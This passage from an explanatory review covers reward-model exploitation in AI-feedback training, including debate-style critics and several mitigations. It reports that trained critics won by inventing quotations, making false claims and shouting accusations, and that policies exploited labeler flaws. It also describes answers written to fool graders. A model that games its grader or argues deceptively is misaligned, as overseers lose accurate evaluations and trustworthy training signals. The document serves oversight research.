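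The limits did not make the critic honest. Some critiques identified steps the solver had skipped, but others complained that the problem did not specify whether numbers were real or complex, or used bold type and capitals to claim that the solution had a fatal flaw. The default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and it often did early in training. But confirming a solution earns the critic almost no reward, and it rarely did so by late in training.

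Kenton and colleagues mostly accept this because they keep only the solver's answers, which must withstand unfair criticism as well as fair. They are more concerned about the word limit, since some subtle errors may take more than 150 words to explain.

A critic that can find errors is also of limited use if the labeler ignores it. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the answer key. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but improved slowly when it had to convince the labeler of the correct verdict. The labeler may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear training signal, or may have changed its first assessment too rarely.

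### A weaker labeler and a rebuttal

The researchers then weakened the labeler by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the policy exploited this labeler faster than the normal one. A critique slowed the decline, and letting the solver respond to the critique slowed it further. With both, accuracy nearly matched that of the normal labeler with a critique alone. Adding the solver's response did not help the normal labeler.

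The arguments were poor. The critic's text contained invented quotations and false claims that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver's replies contained accusations in capital letters. Still, the labeler focused more on the mathematics when it was given a rebuttal, which may explain the improvement.

During training, the solver also learned to ignore instructions to give wrong answers, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as before, with or without a critic. The researchers regard this as a mild test, because a policy that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be much harder to correct.

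### Simpler changes that failed

Kenton and colleagues had the labeler compare two solutions instead of judging one, and rewarded the solution it preferred. The policy exploited the labeler faster than in the baseline, even though the labeler could see a better solution next to a worse one. This happened partly because the labeler's preference depended on more than correctness. The scheme also gives one solution the full reward even when both are wrong.

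The researchers also asked the solver to write short numbered steps so the labeler could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. They suspect the solver used capacity on the format that it would otherwise have used on the mathematics. Having the labeler reason before it judges (covered in an earlier section) has not reliably prevented exploitation either.

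In preliminary runs, a frozen critic did no better than no critic, so Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. They also report a conflicting result from Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by selecting the best of many answers. In that study, a critic improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic as well added little. The results may differ because selecting among existing answers can't produce the new tricks that reinforcement learning can produce.

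### A concurrent experiment with a different outcome

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the critic learned to win with unfounded objections and exploitation of the labeler got worse during training, but the solver's accuracy still rose.

Wells and colleagues used the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B and easier mathematics problems, most of which the model could already solve. They also limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think was necessary to leave room for improvement. The DeepMind policy worked on harder problems and still had much room to improve as both a solver and a critic.

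Accuracy can rise even if the critic gets the labeler to reject most right answers, as long as the labeler rejects wrong answers more often. If it accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, Youden's index $J$ is 0.15, so right answers keep an advantage. But a better critic might reduce $J$ to zero, removing that advantage. Both experiments suggest that an unrestricted critic tends to exploit the labeler, and that how much this harms the solver depends on the details of the game.

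### When does a critique help the labeler?

Before researchers trained policies this way, they mostly tested whether debate made a fixed labeler more accurate. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that debate beat direct questioning when the debaters could see a text that the labeler couldn't. Results were mixed when the labeler had the same information as the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that a labeler was 4 percentage points more accurate when it judged debaters trained to win. Training a model to argue for one side without an opponent brought no such gain.

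*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critique helps, using 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker labeler judged whether the answer was right. In the debate version, another copy of the stronger model read the answer and said whether it agreed. Unlike the DeepMind critic, this one had no incentive to object. The researchers trained neither model.

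| Stronger model | Labeler | Task | Solved by stronger model | Solved by labeler | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
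| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

Macro-F1, described earlier, measures grading accuracy on a scale where 100 is perfect. The critic helped in the first three pairings, and the changes in the last two were not statistically significant. Where the critic helped, the labeler's false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and the labeler rejected right answers about as often as before. Reducing false positives is more useful than reducing false negatives, because a policy can learn to repeat wrong answers that the labeler accepts.

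In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the labeler at telling right answers from wrong ones, but in the other two it was only about as good, so it had little to add. The labelers also used the critiques differently. In sampled transcripts, the successful labelers worked through the problem themselves in at least 91% of their correct verdicts with a critic. GPT-OSS-20B did so in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but only 16–31% with one. In the rest of its correct verdicts with a critic, it mostly summarized the critic's claims.

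Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, and both conditions held in the successful ones and failed in the others, so they can't say which condition matters more. Their follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics and reports that a critic helps only if the labeler is above some threshold of capability. A developer can test for both conditions before training, but needs problems with known answers to compare the critic's accuracy with the labeler's.

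One critique was enough, since adding further speeches left 94–99% of the labeler's verdicts unchanged. Kenton and colleagues, however, found that a rebuttal helped their weakened labeler during training. A likely reason for the difference is that the trained critic often invented objections, while the untrained critics rarely did and so gave the solver little to rebut.

Debate also needed more training steps to reach its peak, because Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch improved the solver. Both projects studied tasks with definite answers, so neither shows that a critic would help a labeler judge advice or essays, where a persuasive objection may be harder to tell from a sound one.

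### Reference answers and checkable criteria

A reference answer can give the labeler information that the models don't already have, which a critic cannot do. In grading experiments by Krumdick and colleagues, labelers lost agreement on questions they had answered wrongly, and expert references restored most of it. But an hour of expert time per question is too expensive for the tens of thousands of prompts in a typical training run. References also don't fix some flaws. The labelers studied by Lyu and colleagues accepted empty responses even when they could see the correct answer.

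An approach that needs fewer resources is to have a program check the parts of an answer that it can. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei did this for questions about images. If a criterion requires the answer to state a certain time, a language model copies the time from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model doesn't see the correct time, so it can't fill it in when the answer omits it. For criteria that need judgment, such as whether two explanations mean the same thing, the language model gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A program could check about 61% of the criteria used to train the labeler.

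Their scoring rule also prevents minor successes from making up for a major failure. Suppose a rubric weights the final answer at 0.6 and the explanation at 0.4. An ordinary weighted sum would give 0.4 to a wrong answer with a good explanation. The new rule gives no reward to an answer that fails an essential criterion.

Yu and colleagues built 1,000 faulty answers, 250 of each kind in the table, to find out how easily a policy could fool this labeler. The figures are the rates at which the labeler wrongly gave them credit.

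| Labeler | Accuracy on ordinary answers | No final answer | Irrelevant | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| No program to check values | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| Labeler can see the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Labeler can see the correct values | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |

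All four versions were almost equally accurate on ordinary answers, so a standard accuracy test would not have shown which was safest. The last row also shows a drawback of reference answers, since a labeler that could see the correct value more often gave credit to answers that never stated it.

However, program checks cut the false-positive rate on deliberately misleading answers only from 21.2% to 18.0%. That lowers their exposure by about 15%, which would probably delay exploitation without preventing it. Measuring exposure before training, as Lyu and colleagues did, would show which remaining flaws the policy is likely to find.

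The researchers then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on three datasets, with either the full rubrics or a reward for the final answer alone. Models trained with the full rubrics averaged 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for the final-answer reward and 73.5 before training. This shows that the extra criteria helped, but not that checking them by program helped during training, because the researchers didn't train a policy on the same rubrics with an ordinary labeler. They also picked the best checkpoint of each run by its scores on the same benchmarks, which somewhat inflates all the trained models' scores.

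Several leading models wrote the rubrics. Yu and colleagues note that a policy can't learn what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that correct grading against an incomplete rubric can still make the policy's answers longer and less accurate.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

If experts can't write a reference for every question, they can label a small sample and use it to correct the AI labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) describes the problem with two probabilities. For a given pair of answers, $g$ is the chance that a person prefers the first, and $\tilde{g}$ is the chance that the labeler does. The AI labels are biased wherever

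$$\tilde{g} \neq g$$

Liu and colleagues report that this line of work has produced guarantees for recovering human preferences from many biased AI labels and a small number of human ones.

In an invented example, an AI labeler prefers the longer answer in 80% of 100,000 comparisons. People label a random 400 of these and prefer the longer answer in 55%, while the labeler prefers it in 80% of the same 400. A simple correction subtracts this 25-point difference from the labeler's overall 80%, which gives an estimate of 55%. If the labeler and the people disagree only when the labeler wrongly prefers the longer answer, the margin of error is about 4.2 points, compared with 4.9 points for the 400 human labels alone. Once the human sample has corrected their bias, the 100,000 AI labels add about as much precision as 130 more human labels would.

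Such a small saving is consistent with the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved for labelers no more accurate than the policy.

An average correction also misses errors confined to a narrow kind of question. In Yue and Vance's experiments, 17 of 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. If such questions were equally common in a larger pool, a random sample of 400 would contain about nine. Someone who thought to group those nine together might notice the labeler's bias, but the bias would hardly affect the average. The correction also applies only to answers like those in the sample, so the developer has to measure it again as the policy changes. Human preference labels cost a dollar or more each, so 400 are cheap, but labeling hundreds of examples for every kind of question would be expensive.

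### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL penalty or an early stop requires no new labels, but both restrict good changes along with bad ones. Liu and colleagues write the penalized objective as the expected reward minus the KL divergence multiplied by a weight, here called $\beta$. If training reached the best possible trade-off between the two, the new probability of an answer $y$ would be proportional to

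$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that 20% of the starting policy's answers are right and earn 0.8 on average, because the labeler rejects some of them. For simplicity, give each right answer a fixed score of 0.8. Another 2% contain a flaw that always earns 1, and the remaining 78% are wrong and earn nothing. The formula gives these results:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Right answers | Flawed answers | Average reward |
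|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 35% | 4% | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 8% | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 74% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 42% | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 15% | 85% | 0.97 |

With a strong penalty, the policy keeps most of the wrong answers it began with. If the penalty is weak, answers with the flaw become dominant because they score slightly higher than right answers. The best weight in the table is 0.2, but the reward keeps rising as the weight falls below that, so a developer who looks only at the reward would choose a penalty that is too weak.

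Ye and colleagues encountered this trade-off in practice and found no setting that worked well with a weak labeler. The penalty can still prevent severe damage, as it did in Yue and Vance's experiments, where policies trained without it lost much of their knowledge.

Early stopping also requires a way to decide when to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with a weak labeler, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200, but finding that step required physicians' criteria that were not part of the reward. When no such criteria exist, the gap they calculated from the policy's own probabilities may help.

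Another option is to lower the reward wherever the score is uncertain. Liu and colleagues describe a reward of the form

$$r_{\text{cautious}} = r - \lambda s$$

where $s$ measures uncertainty, for instance by how much several reward models disagree, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the deduction. With $\lambda = 1$, an answer with an average score of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.3 gets 0.6, while one with 0.8 and 0.05 gets 0.75. This discourages the policy from exploiting the quirks of a single reward model. If all the models learned from the same labeler, however, they may agree on its mistakes, and the deduction will be small exactly where the policy needs it. Juries of labelers have the same weakness.

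### Retraining the labeler on new answers

It is hard to teach a labeler to reject a flaw that is rare before training. If the flaw appears in 0.5% of the policy's answers, a sample of 500 contains only two or three examples. If training raises that rate to 40%, a new sample of the same size contains about 200, so retraining on fresh answers gives the labeler much more to learn from. By then the policy has learned the flaw, which is one reason to restart it from an earlier version.

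In Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiment, retraining with such restarts reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it, even though a gold model supplied correct labels each time.

AI-feedback training has no gold model. If the old labeler supplies the new labels, it will accept most of the 200 flawed answers again, and retraining will reinforce its mistake. Yu and colleagues avoided this by training their labeler on the combined verdicts of several leading models, which raised its accuracy on individual criteria from 71.7% to 95.0%. A developer whose policy is already better than every available labeler cannot do this. Higher accuracy on ordinary answers also does not guarantee that a labeler will resist exploitation. The specially trained labeler that Lyu and colleagues tested was more accurate than the original but accepted two kinds of flaw more often.

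The developer can ask people to label the new answers instead. At a dollar per comparison, 10,000 comparisons in each of four rounds would cost at least $40,000, and the people would also need to recognize the flaw.
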